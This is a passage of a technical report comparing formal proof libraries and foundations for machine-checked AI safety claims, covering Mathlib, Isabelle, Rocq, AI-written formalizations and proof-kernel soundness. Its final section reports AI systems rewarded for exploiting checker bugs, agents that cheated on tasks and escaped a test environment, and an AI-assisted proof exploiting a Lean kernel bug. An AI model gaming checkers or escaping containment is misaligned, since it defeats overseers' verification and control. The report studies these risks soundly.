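Language models still benefit from proof automation. When Viennot and colleagues made Rocq's automatic arithmetic tactics available from the start, agents solved 99 problems they had previously failed and failed 5 they had previously solved, out of 488 attempts. This gain was larger than that from any other change to the interface, though the experiment's rules had stopped agents from importing those tactics themselves. Older models needed such help even more. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on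 the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, quote an earlier finding that GPT-3.5 often got the overall structure of a proof right but failed on the low-level details that hammers are good at.

Automation can also keep proofs short, which helps anyone who has to recheck them, such as an auditor who wants to rerun a proof after every software update. At the speed at which a laptop checks Amazon's Isabelle proof, 180 million lines of Rocq would take 15 days. This is only a rough guide, because lines of Rocq and Isabelle aren't equivalent.

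Some difficulties have little to do with automation or foundations. A hammer can prove that each step preserves an invariant, but someone has to find the invariant first, and OpenAI's models often failed to do this in TLA+.

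## Library coverage of probability, decision processes and physical dynamics

The bound `harm (T p q) C 3 .W ≤ 0.004` fits on one line because Lean's library already defines real numbers and finite sums. The author had to define little more than the states, the actions, the models and `harm`. A claim about a water tank with random inflow would also need measures, random processes and differential equations, and the team would have to define any that the library lacked. SampCert, Amazon's verified privacy software, contains over 12,000 lines of proof, according to Lean's developers. It would have needed many more if the library had not already included Fourier analysis.

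### Five libraries and who runs them

*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) gives line counts for several large libraries. Mathlib's theorem count comes from *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026), the Isabelle figures from the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Statistics*, and the Metamath count from *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026).

| Library | Foundation | Size |
|---|---|---|
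| Mathlib (Lean) | dependent type theory | 1.9 million lines in 2025; 285,000 theorems in August 2026 |
| Mathematical Components (Rocq) | dependent type theory | 150,000 lines |
| Archive of Formal Proofs (Isabelle) | mostly simple type theory | 5.4 million lines; about 325,400 lemmas |
| Mizar Mathematical Library | set theory | 3.7 million lines |
| set.mm (Metamath) | set theory | 28,229 theorems |

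The theorem counts are hard to compare. In *Size of lean/mathlib*, Huch (2025) tried to count only theorems that people had stated themselves, and got different numbers from Mathlib's own statistics, which include theorems that Lean generates automatically. His search for words such as "theorem" and "lemma" also misses results that Lean users declare as "instances", including one that is roughly the Heine–Borel theorem. The Metamath figure excludes "mathboxes", sections where individual users keep their own work, which have long contained much of Metamath's measure theory and probability.

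Mathlib is a single connected library, and its maintainers want general definitions that work with the rest of it. Somebody must review every change. Rothgang counts 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, of whom 28 are maintainers who can accept a contribution. The Archive of Formal Proofs works more like a journal. It has eight editors, referees review each submission, and entries may define the same concept in different ways. The core library that comes with Isabelle has about 15 active maintainers and no formal process for outside contributions, according to slides published by EuroProofNet, a European research network. Mizar has required reviews since 2006.

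About half of the articles in the Archive of Formal Proofs verify particular algorithms, so Baanen and colleagues consider Mizar arguably the larger library of mathematics. For safety work, those articles may be the more useful half. The Archive has an entry on firewall policies, which is close to the demonstration Dalrymple had in mind, and one on a verified checker of safe-distance rules for autonomous vehicles.

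Libraries also change. When Mathlib's developers rename a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months but triggers a warning. Whoever writes a safety claim must either stay with one version of the library or check after each update that the definitions used in the claim still mean the same thing. Mathlib's developers have also built a prototype tool that warns about subtraction of natural numbers, the operation that hid an overflowing tank in an earlier example.

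### Probability and Markov kernels

A Markov kernel takes each state to a probability distribution over next states. Under the run-and-repair controller, for example, the three-state machine's Markov kernel takes W to the distribution that gives W probability 1 − p and D probability p. Mathlib's definition, as described by Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, is slightly more general:

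```
structure Kernel (X Y : Type) [MeasurableSpace X] [MeasurableSpace Y] where
  toFun       : X → Measure Y
  measurable' : Measurable toFun
```

A kernel is a Markov kernel if every measure it assigns has total 1. The kernel's second field requires that, for each measurable set B of next states, the probability of landing in B is a measurable function of the current state. Without this, one couldn't average that probability over a random current state. Every function on a finite set of states meets the condition, but for a tank whose level is a real number, the specification writer has to prove it.

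Degenne's development is about 10,000 lines long. It includes ways to combine Markov kernels, as well as conditional and posterior distributions, which a Bayesian world model needs. It builds on work that Johannes Hölzl added to Mathlib in 2019 after doing similar work in Isabelle/HOL. In Rocq, the main development is MathComp-Analysis, a companion to Mathematical Components that covers measures, integrals and kernels. Mizar has had basic probability since 1989.

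Mathlib again uses an invented value for some ways of combining two kernels. These make sense only if both kernels are "s-finite", meaning that each is a countable sum of finite kernels, and Mathlib sets the result to zero if either is not. A specification that combined kernels without meeting this condition could therefore assign harm a probability of zero, as the disconnected alarm did. All Markov kernels are s-finite, so the author can avoid this problem by stating that every kernel in the model is a Markov kernel.

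### Decision processes and learning theory

Isabelle has two definitions of a Markov decision process. Hölzl's library of Markov models omits actions and gives each state a non-empty set of distributions over next states. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's 2021 Archive entry on verified algorithms for solving Markov decision processes builds on a definition that gives each state a set of available actions, which is closer to this report's HOL version of the machine. The main Rocq development is CertRL, which Vajjha and colleagues used for their grid world.

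The best-known of these algorithms is value iteration. It starts with a guess of how good each state is, then repeatedly improves the guess by assuming that the controller picks the best available action. If we changed `harm` to use the safest available action at each step instead of `π s`, it would be a version of value iteration with a fixed number of steps. We need this theory to prove that no other controller is safer, but not to prove a bound for one given controller, because fixing the controller reduces the decision process to a simple chain of states.

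Learning theory could help justify the world model itself. Engineers might estimate p from maintenance records, and a proof about the estimate's likely error could support the range 0.01 to 0.02. Mathlib defines sub-Gaussian random variables, whose averages are rarely far from their expected value. Reservoir, Lean's package registry, lists StatsMLlib, a Mathlib-based library for high-dimensional statistics and statistical learning theory. In 2025 Shangtong Zhang used Lean to prove that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, converges under suitable conditions. In Rocq, Bagnall and Stewart's MLCert proves bounds on how often a trained classifier will be wrong on new data.

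### Dynamics, temporal logic and neural networks

Mathlib and Isabelle both have Picard–Lindelöf, the basic theorem giving conditions under which a differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting point. Isabelle's library, begun by Immler and Hölzl, also includes a verified solver that computes guaranteed bounds on solutions. Huerta y Munive added tools for verifying hybrid systems. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs also has a type system for physical quantities, so adding litres to minutes can be a type error even in simple type theory. Random noise in continuous time is less well covered. Rothgang lists Brownian motion and stochastic integrals, which stochastic differential equations require, as an ongoing project in Lean.

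TLA+ has temporal logic built in. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs has many entries on temporal logic, including a 2024 proof checker for a temporal logic with time limits and a 2025 entry on formulas about missions of fixed length. LeanLTL provides several temporal logics for Lean.

The Archive has a 2025 proof of the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem does not help bound the errors of a particular trained network. Certigrad, an early Lean project, proved that a program computes the right gradients for training, but this does not establish that the trained network is safe.

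### Sets of probability measures

ARIA wanted to combine probability with nondeterminism, and credal sets are one way to do it. Existing libraries cover part of this for discrete states. Hölzl's definition of a decision process gives each state a set of distributions, and his library computes the highest and lowest probability of reaching a given state. In Rocq, Affeldt and colleagues defined convex sets of distributions with finitely many outcomes, and the operations needed to run one random, nondeterministic program after another.

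The last column of the table below lists what none of the developments in that row cover. An empty cell does not mean that nobody has done the work.

| Area | Set theory | Simple type theory | Dependent type theory | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures and Markov kernels | Mizar, Metamath | Isabelle | Mathlib, MathComp-Analysis | no major gap |
| Infinite trajectories | | Isabelle | Mathlib | stochastic differential equations |
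| Decision processes | | Hölzl; Schäffeler and Abdulaziz | CertRL | general continuous state spaces |
| Learning theory | | | StatsMLlib, Zhang, MLCert | reinforcement learning with large networks |
| Differential equations, hybrid systems | | Immler and Hölzl; Huerta y Munive | Mathlib | random jumps combined with continuous change |
| Temporal logic | TLA+ | Archive entries | LeanLTL | no major gap |
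| Neural networks | | universal approximation theorem | MLCert, Certigrad | networks with a hundred million parameters |
| Sets of measures | | Hölzl (discrete) | Affeldt and colleagues (finite) | credal sets on continuous spaces |

The gaps in the last column matter little for the three-state machine, but several of the missing topics are on ARIA's list of requirements. A team that wanted continuous states, noise and credal sets together would have to write a lot of new theory in any of the three foundations.

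### From one step to infinite trajectories

The probability of harm within three steps is a finite sum. But suppose the engineers want to claim that the machine runs for at least 500 steps, on average, before it causes harm. For fixed p and q, the average is

```
(1 + 1/p) / q
```

which is 510 in the worst case, p = 0.02 and q = 0.10. There is no limit on how long harm may take, so the number of steps depends on the whole infinite trajectory. The one-step probabilities only tell us directly about finite stretches. For example, the machine stays in W for one step and then degrades with probability (1 − p)p. To treat the waiting time as an ordinary random variable, we need a probability measure on infinite trajectories.

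One could avoid this by defining the average as an infinite sum of finite probabilities. But each new question about the long run might then need its own definition, which readers would have to check.

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem provides the probability measure on infinite trajectories, so users do not have to construct one for each model. Let X₀, X₁, X₂, … be the state spaces at each step, and let κₙ be a Markov kernel that takes the history x₀, …, xₙ to a distribution over the next state. Then exactly one Markov kernel from X₀ to infinite trajectories agrees with κ₀, …, κₙ₋₁ on the first n steps, for every n. Since κₙ can depend on n and on the whole history, the theorem covers wear probabilities that change over time and controllers with memory. It holds for all measurable spaces, whereas the better-known Kolmogorov extension theorem restricts which spaces are allowed.

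*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) sketches the proof. The first step is to assign a probability to each event that depends on finitely many steps, such as "in D at step 7". A theorem of Carathéodory extends these probabilities to all measurable events, provided that whenever a shrinking sequence of finite-step events has no trajectory in common, their probabilities tend to zero. Suppose instead that the probabilities all stay at or above some ε > 0. Then some state x₁ keeps every event's probability at or above ε, given that the trajectory starts with x₁. Given x₁, some x₂ does the same, and so on. The resulting trajectory x₁, x₂, … belongs to every event in the sequence, which contradicts the assumption that the events have no trajectory in common.

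### How Isabelle and Mathlib state the theorem

In Mathlib, the one-step Markov kernels and the resulting measure have these types:

```
κ        : (n : ℕ) → Kernel (Π i : Iic n, X i) (X (n + 1))
traj κ a : Kernel (Π i : Iic a, X i) (Π n, X n)
```

`Iic n` contains the numbers from 0 to n, so `Π i : Iic n, X i` is the type of histories up to step n. Given a history up to step a, `traj κ a` returns a probability measure on complete trajectories. Isabelle's version, in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Projective_Family*, starts from roughly this:

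```
fixes P :: nat ⇒ (nat ⇒ 'a) ⇒ 'a measure
  and M :: nat ⇒ 'a measure
```

`M n` is the state space at step n, and `P n x` is the distribution of the state at step n after the history x. The spaces `M n` must all have the same type `'a`, but they can differ because each has its own carrier set. Marion slightly overstates the restriction by describing the Isabelle version as limited to a single space X, repeated at every step, because Isabelle/HOL lacks dependent types.

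Suppose the engineers fit an alarm to the machine at step 10, so that from then on its state includes whether the alarm is on. Both Lean and Isabelle can represent this. In Lean, `X n` can be `State` before step 10 and `State × Bool` from step 10 on. In Isabelle, every state would have the type `State × bool`, so the specification needs an alarm value even for the first ten steps, when the machine has no alarm. The carrier sets for those steps would contain only states with the alarm off.

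Lean's more precise types made the proof harder. As with vector lengths, Lean treats X (n + 1 − 1) and X n as different types. The products (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are also different types. On paper, it makes no difference whether we combine the first two of three Markov kernels first or the last two, but in Lean the two results have different types, so we can't state that they are equal without converting between the products.

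Marion avoided most of these conversions by changing what he defined. The textbook proof uses Markov kernels that take a history up to step a to the stretch from a + 1 to b. Marion's take it to the complete history up to step b, including the part already known. The output of one then has exactly the right type to be the input of the next:

```
partialTraj κ b c ∘ₖ partialTraj κ a b = partialTraj κ a c
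```

This holds when a ≤ b ≤ c. The Isabelle proof avoids the type problem by representing every history as an infinite sequence. Marion considers Isabelle's theorem less practical because it gives a measure on trajectories, while Mathlib's lets the user start from any history. A system monitoring the machine could use Mathlib's theorem to update its risk estimate. For instance, if the latest state is D, the probability of harm at the next step is q, which may be as high as 10 per cent.

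Users of the theorem encounter few of these difficulties. If the states have the same type at every step, as in the original machine, the user sets X n to `State` for all n and rarely needs a cast.

### What the running examples could import

With Mathlib's measure on trajectories, the claim about the machine becomes:

```
traj (κ p q) 0 start {ω | ∃ n ≤ 3, ω n = .H} ≤ 0.004
```

Here `κ p q` is the machine's Markov kernel under the run-and-repair controller, repeated at every step, and `start` is the history that contains only W. The set in braces contains the trajectories that reach H by step 3. This version doesn't use `harm`, the recursive function that the earlier specification had to define. Readers need to know more probability theory to understand it, but they can rely on a definition that others have reviewed and used.

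The team would still have to define the states, the actions, the controller and `κ`, and prove that the probabilities are valid. They would also have to prove that the probability above equals pq(2 − p), using Mathlib's theorem that `partialTraj` gives the distribution of the first few steps of a trajectory.

Isabelle could supply more of the model class. In Hölzl's library, the set for state W would contain one distribution for each p between 0.01 and 0.02, and the set for D one for each q between 0.05 and 0.10. The specification would then bound the highest probability of reaching H. The library allows a new choice from the set at each step, which corresponds to the reading in which p may change over time. If the engineers meant one fixed p, the bound would still hold, but might be higher than necessary for some claims.

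For the water tank, the amount of new theory the team must write depends on the claim they want to prove. While the valve is open, 4 litres a minute flow out and at most 3 flow in, so the level falls by at least 1 litre a minute. The proof needs only a standard theorem about derivatives, which both libraries have. To bound the chance of an overflow in any year, the team would have to combine the differential equation with a model of a valve that sticks at random times, and would probably have to write much of that theory themselves.

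### Libraries that language models write in weeks

A library's size no longer reflects years of human work. *FormaTheoria* (2026) presents 994,000 lines of Lean, built from the mathematical literature as a step towards formalising the classification of finite simple groups. That is more than half the size of Mathlib in 2025. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is nearly seven times as long as Mathlib was then. A team took six years to formalise the odd order theorem in Rocq, and Rothgang now lists it among the theorems that AI has formalised.

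A team that prefers a foundation with a smaller library can now reasonably plan to have AI write the missing theorems. Bryant and colleagues report that John Harrison has used language models to formalise an entire probability textbook in HOL Light. Their own topology library in Isabelle took 24 active days and would have cost about $8,900 at the model's list price.

The definitions, however, can be wrong, as the faulty definition of a topology showed. Bryant and colleagues also found problems that make their library harder to use. It defines "countable" twice, although Isabelle already had an identical definition. No general theorem connects its carrier-set topologies to Isabelle's existing type class, so a user can't easily apply results from one to the other, and some chapters awkwardly mix the two.

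The new library's proof of the Urysohn metrization theorem, which gives conditions under which a topology comes from a notion of distance, takes 1,196 lines, not counting helper lemmas. Paulson had Claude prove the same theorem with Isabelle's existing definitions, and that proof takes 275 lines in total. The models that wrote the new library also never registered its definitions with Isabelle's automatic simplifier, so its proofs expand definitions by hand 8,160 times. Anyone who builds on the library will have to expand them by hand too or register them first.

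Duplicate definitions are a bigger problem for a safety claim than long proofs. If two AI-written libraries define the probability of harm for their controllers slightly differently, a bound proved in one may not hold in the other. Somebody has to prove that the definitions agree before the results can be combined.

The amount of reading is manageable, however, because the topology library has only 199 definitions in over 85,000 lines. Bryant and colleagues estimate that experts could clean it up in days rather than weeks, but Mathlib's experience suggests those experts may be hard to find. Rothgang says that AI-generated code isn't yet good enough for Mathlib and that too much of it could burn out the reviewers. Mathlib requires contributors to disclose their use of AI, and a separate library, Tau Ceti, collects AI-generated mathematics that builds on Mathlib.

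An old library's main remaining advantage is therefore that many people have used and corrected its definitions. A team can keep this advantage by having language models build on those definitions and prove that any new definitions agree with them. For the three-state machine, the models would have to prove that `harm` always equals the corresponding probability under `traj`.

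## The same mathematics formalised in different foundations

Bryant and colleagues had language models write a topology library in Isabelle, and it has a counterpart in set theory based on the same textbook. Such pairs are rare, and they are the most direct evidence on how much the choice of logic matters. Ideally, the same people would formalise the same mathematics twice with equal tools, libraries and budgets. Nobody has done this, so we have to check what else differed within each pair.

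### A topology textbook in Megalodon

The book is James Munkres's *Topology*, whose part on general topology has 39 sections. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, describes having language models, mostly OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, formalise it in Megalodon, the checker for higher-order set theory. The models started from a library by Megalodon's main developer, Chad Brown. The library covers basic set theory and the surreal numbers, which include the real numbers, but very little analysis.

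A script checked the terminal every minute and, if nothing had changed, prompted the model again to read a file of instructions and carry on. Urban estimates that the script sent this prompt 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. Some of the instructions came from accidents. For example, one forbids throwing away finished work, because the model had once discarded 9,000 lines.

Those two weeks produced about 130,000 lines for about $100 in subscription fees. The real cost was higher, since a pricing tool put the model's calls at roughly $300 a day at list rates. The model left significant gaps, marked with the word `admit`, but it fully proved several famous theorems, including the Urysohn lemma and the Tietze extension theorem. Both concern normal spaces, in which any two disjoint closed sets have disjoint open sets around them. The Urysohn lemma states that for disjoint closed sets A and B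 in such a space, some continuous function is 0 on A and 1 on B. The Tietze extension theorem states that a continuous real-valued function on a closed subset extends to a continuous function on the whole space.

Formalising the Tietze theorem took about 20 hours. Suppose a continuous function f on a closed subset has values between −1 and 1. The Urysohn lemma gives a continuous function on the whole space that differs from f by at most 2/3 on the subset. Repeating the step on the remaining difference reduces the error to 4/9, then 8/27, and so on. The sum of these functions is the extension, and it is continuous because the series converges uniformly. But the model's treatment of uniform limits relied on complete metric spaces, which Munkres defines eight sections after the Tietze theorem.

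The model tried to move the material on limits forward, got an error message, and kept adding terms one at a time. After twelve terms the approximation error is below 1 per cent, but no finite number of terms guarantees an exact extension. The model eventually moved the prerequisites too and finished the proof. According to Urban, about 6,000 lines of this work did not help the final argument.

### The same book in Isabelle/HOL

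Two months later Bryant and colleagues, who include Urban, repeated the experiment in Isabelle/HOL. No person wrote any of the code. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the definitions, the theorem statements and many of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6 then filled the last 51 gaps. After 24 active days, the library had 85,472 lines and 806 proved results, of which 195 correspond to numbered results in the book and 611 are helper lemmas.

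The team eventually settled on a fixed procedure. The model outlined a proof with Isabelle's placeholder `sorry` at every step, and Isabelle checked that the outline was well formed. Sledgehammer then attempted all the steps in one pass, and the model replaced each placeholder with the fastest proof found. If Sledgehammer failed on a step, the model split it into smaller ones. In Megalodon the model had to write nearly all the details itself, because Megalodon's hammer can't turn an external prover's answer into a Megalodon proof.

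Isabelle's stronger tools also needed more supervision. People stepped in 129 times during the Claude phase, including 59 times to correct the model. The most common complaint was that Claude had inserted an automatic tactic that searched for a long time without success. This phase cost about $160 in subscription fees, a small fraction of the list price.

### What the line counts show

Both projects report the lengths of their main proofs:

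| Theorem | Megalodon, own proof | Isabelle, own proof | Isabelle, whole section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urysohn lemma | 2,964 | 287 | 3,126 |
| Tietze extension theorem | 10,369 | 324 | 3,597 |
| Urysohn metrization theorem | 2,174 | 1,196 | 3,373 |

If we count only the theorems' own proofs, Isabelle's is ten times shorter than Megalodon's for the Urysohn lemma and 32 times shorter for the Tietze theorem. This is mostly because the models moved the work in Isabelle into about 20 helper lemmas for each theorem. With those lemmas included, the Isabelle section for the Urysohn lemma is slightly longer than the Megalodon proof, and the section for the Tietze theorem is about a third as long. However, the Megalodon proof of the Tietze theorem probably still contains most of the 6,000 useless lines, and it would have about 4,400 lines without them.

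The section totals aren't a fair comparison either, because they include other theorems from the same section, while the Megalodon figures leave out that project's helper lemmas. The Megalodon proof of the Urysohn lemma refers directly to 85 earlier definitions and theorems.

The metrization theorem allows the closest comparison, because the Isabelle version is also one long proof that the model did not split up. It is a little over half as long as its counterpart. Claude wrote another Isabelle proof for Paulson in about two and a half hours, using Isabelle's existing definitions and lemmas. At 275 lines, that proof is less than a quarter as long as the first. For this theorem, reusing a library within one foundation made more difference to the proof's length than changing foundations.

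Two other projects used the same book. John Harrison has been formalising it in HOL Light with language models, and Hahn and De Lon have formalised the Urysohn lemma in Naproche, which checks proofs written in a restricted form of ordinary mathematical English. Bryant and colleagues give no proof lengths for either, so neither project helps to separate the effect of the logic from that of the library.

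### What remains for the logic to explain

Several things besides the logic changed between the two Munkres experiments, although Bryant and colleagues call the pair perhaps the cleanest comparison of its kind.

The libraries differed most. Isabelle's library already contained much real analysis, and the Megalodon project had to build much of this itself. One Megalodon proof takes 413 lines to show that the function 1 − x is continuous. Isabelle also had the stronger hammer, which can select relevant facts from the library as well as rebuild proofs. The Isabelle project ran ten days longer and could draw on Urban's earlier experience. The Megalodon project included exercises, which the Isabelle project largely skipped. The exercises inflate Megalodon's total, but not the figures in the table.

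According to Bryant and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.2 had already proved the chapters containing all three theorems in the table before the newer model, Claude, joined the project. Claude's work may help explain why the Isabelle version has no gaps, but it doesn't explain why those proofs are shorter.

The logics also differed less in use than in principle. The models used carrier sets in Isabelle, so a space is a set X with a collection of open sets, as in Megalodon, and the theorems look much the same in both systems. Isabelle's types still helped with numbers, because in Megalodon a proof that chains two inequalities must first show that everything in them is a number. The last gap in the Tietze proof was apparently of this kind, since the model closed it by supplying a missing fact about one function value and then applying the transitivity of ≤.

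Such side conditions are a drawback of set theory, but nobody has measured how many of the 130,000 lines they account for. Isabelle also had the better library and automation, so the logic probably explains only part of the factor of 1.8 between the two long metrization proofs.

Reviewers of the Isabelle version found that its theorem on finite products of compact spaces covers only two spaces, and that its Lemma 23.1 merely unfolds a definition. The same two faults appear in the Megalodon version, in Urban's list of major results, which ChatGPT selected. ChatGPT also graded the statements, and praised the two-space theorem for a "nontrivial induction" that a statement about two spaces doesn't need. These mistakes came from how language models read the book, and neither foundation prevented them.

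The Isabelle version wrongly defined a topology so that open sets could contain points outside the space. The set-theoretic version in Megalodon has a fully proved lemma whose name, `topology_elem_subset`, suggests that its definition rules this out. Higher-order logic did not require the mistake, so the set-theoretic version did better here, but this doesn't show that set theory is better in general.

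Urban points out that Megalodon is almost unknown, so ChatGPT had seen very little of it in training, yet the model still produced long, correct proofs. A team that prefers an unusual foundation for its safety specifications therefore need not assume that language models can't use it.

### The Odd Order theorem in Rocq and Lean

The Odd Order theorem gives some idea of how much two formalizations can differ when both use dependent type theory. It states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that it can be built up in stages from commutative groups. Gonthier and collaborators completed a proof in Rocq in 2012. *FormaTheoria* presents a later proof in Lean, which AI agents wrote as part of their larger work on finite groups.

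Both developments follow the same two books and keep the books' division into sections. The Rocq version has 34 files and 40,549 lines, while the Lean version has 537 files and 626,021 lines, about fifteen times as many lines. The ratio for individual sections ranges from 0.2 to 34.9. In one section of the book on character theory, the Lean version has eighty times as many definitions and theorems as the Rocq version.

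The developers of the Lean version warn against reading much into the overall ratio. The Rocq proof relies on Mathematical Components, a library whose group theory was written largely for this theorem, so some of what counts as project code in Lean is library code in Rocq. Rocq's proof language SSReflect is also designed for short scripts, and the Lean agents may have created many small lemmas that a person would have merged or avoided. For these reasons, and because line counts don't measure effort, the ratio doesn't show that the Lean version took fifteen times the labour or that its proof is harder or worse.

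The proofs also differ in places. For one step, the Rocq team followed an appendix based on work by Lluís Puig, while the Lean agents proved an older theorem of George Glauberman. The two books also define one term differently. One requires a condition to hold for every subgroup of a particular kind, and the other requires it for at least one such subgroup. The Lean version uses the stronger definition and the Rocq version the weaker. A standard theorem shows they are equivalent, so the choice does not affect the result.

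The proofs also differ in the axioms they use, and this difference probably does reflect the culture around each system. The Rocq proof adds no axioms and works with algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients) instead of using real analysis. The Lean proof uses Mathlib's real and complex numbers and depends on Lean's three standard axioms. An auditor who objects to the axiom of choice would prefer the Rocq version, but few people who rely on a safety proof are likely to care about the axioms.

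If two proofs in the same family of foundations can differ by a factor of fifteen, a difference of that size between proofs in set theory, simple type theory and dependent type theory is not evidence about the logic.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of Claude agents had written in Lean over 11 days in August. It uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem. They supplied no mathematics, though they sometimes suggested what to work on first.

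Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Agents could choose a statement from the graph, prove it and let others build on it. Each statement also had a plain-language description, which made it easier to find and reuse. The logic stayed the same between attempts. The model did too, so The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* attributes the later success to the platform.

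The run used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web estimates that these would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, though Anthropic presumably paid less to run its own.

Kevin Buzzard, the man in the headline, has a five-year grant of £1 million to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he says he thinks we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the result, because he was already 99.9 per cent sure that the proof was correct. But he is excited by what it shows about machines. If AI can formalise thousands of pages of existing literature in 11 days, he expects it to start checking new research as it appears. He also hopes it will expose papers that assume results "known to the experts" without proof.

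Buzzard compiled the code and confirmed that it checks. As he explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), his own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Even there, compilation took nearly 20 times as long as for Mathlib. An auditor of a safety proof on this scale would need similar equipment.

The project shows that a very large formalization in dependent type theory is feasible for a well-funded AI team. It can't show that dependent types made the formalization feasible, because nobody has completed the proof in another foundation. Claude also had a head start in Lean, since it used Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one. Claude's main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 or more, and for smaller primes the theorem relies on earlier Lean work by people.

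Isabelle/HOL has schemes, but a team using it would first have to build much of the other number theory and geometry. If the proof took 30 days instead of 11, the missing library could easily be the reason. A fair test would give the same model the same budget in both systems and count the work of building missing prerequisites separately.

Fermat's Last Theorem is also unusually easy to state. Buzzard contrasts it with the classification of finite simple groups. The company Axiom announced in November 2026 that its AI had proved the classification in Lean. To know what that theorem means, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of its 26 exceptional groups. Safety specifications are likely to be hard to check for the same reason, since terms such as "harm" need long definitions.

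## Soundness of the proof checker

Someone who has read every definition in a safety claim still relies on the proof kernel. If the kernel has a soundness bug, meaning that it accepts an invalid proof, the claim may be false even though it states exactly what its author meant. Such a bug usually shows up as a proof of False, a proposition that should have no proof and that implies every other statement.

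Soundness bugs used to do little damage because people who ran into one usually noticed that the conclusion was absurd, and few people went looking for them. Tjark Weber pointed out, in a discussion with Makarius Wenzel on Isabelle's mailing list, that proof assistants had evolved among users who typically act in good faith. But training that rewards an AI system for every accepted proof also rewards it for finding a bug. According to Carneiro, soundness bugs are rare and tend to be in poorly tested code, where the developer never thought of the error. An AI system that tries thousands of strange inputs can reach such code, though ordinary users seldom do.

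In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) describe AI-written proofs and AI-written cyberattacks as products of the same loop, in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a checker keeps those that pass. They recount how agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 by combining several unknown vulnerabilities. Most of the agents had already completed their assigned task by cheating. Kang and Kim conclude that a proof of safety moves some of the risk elsewhere, including to the checker, rather than removing all of it.

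### What each proof kernel contains

Metamath has the simplest checker. Each step of a proof refers to an earlier statement and specifies what to substitute for its variables. The checker makes the substitution, confirms that certain variables stay distinct, and compares the resulting string of symbols with the one required. It contains no rules for "and", "for all" or sets, because the axioms of logic and set theory are entries in the library. Definitions are also entered as axioms, so a separate tool has to confirm that they are harmless.

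HOL Light's proof kernel is a single file of about 500 lines, according to a commenter on Hacker News. It contains the few rules of simple type theory and nothing about lists or recursion. The code that creates inductive types is in a separate file, *ind_types.ml*, which has 1,555 lines in Debian's copy (2013).

HOL systems derive inductive types from existing types, while Lean and Rocq build them into the logic. Berghofer and Wenzel (1999), in *Inductive datatypes in HOL*, mention a third option, asserting the properties of each new type as axioms, but that risks a contradiction.

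In HOL, for example, a program outside the proof kernel could define the type of the machine's three states, W, D and H, as a type whose members correspond to the numbers 0, 1 and 2. It would then have to prove that the three states are different and that there are no others. If a bug made it represent D and H by the same number, its proof of D ≠ H would fail and the user would see an error message, but no false theorem could result. *Foundational, Compositional (Co)datatypes for Higher-Order Logic* calls this approach "a harsh taskmaster", because the developers have to reduce every convenient feature to subsets of existing types.

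Lean's proof kernel itself checks that the declaration of `State` is legitimate and generates a rule, called the recursor, for recursion and induction over the states. According to Lean's release notes, until August 2026 the kernel installed this rule without checking it again, so a mistake in the code that generates recursors could make a false theorem provable.

The core language of Rocq also includes recursive functions. Lean's and Rocq's kernels evaluate such functions when they compare types, and they have to make sure that the functions terminate, because otherwise a function that called itself forever could count as a proof of anything. This takes much more code than HOL Light's kernel contains, and a mistake in any of it could be a soundness bug.

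### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

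The proof was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to Lean's treatment of nested inductive types. Leonardo de Moura is Lean's creator. A nested type refers to itself inside another inductive type, as in this declaration of a fault tree, which safety engineers use to break a failure down into its causes:

```
inductive FaultTree where
  | node : List FaultTree → FaultTree
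```

To process such a declaration, the proof kernel creates a temporary one that contains its own copy of the list type, as a discussion on the Lean Zulip forum explains. In some cases the copy omitted a parameter of the original type, and the kernel never checked that parameter. Lean's elaborator does check it, so the bug could not affect anyone who wrote ordinary Lean code in good faith.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers proposed a fix within an hour and released it the same day. De Moura stresses that the bug was in the program, not in Lean's type theory. This is why adding a missing check was enough to fix it, but anyone who relies on a proof also relies on the program that checks it.

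Nanoda did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, a missing check on expressions that extract a field from a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug and nanoda's current version had a fix, but a week-old version accepted Kumar's file. The proof was constructed so that the expression Lean failed to inspect was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

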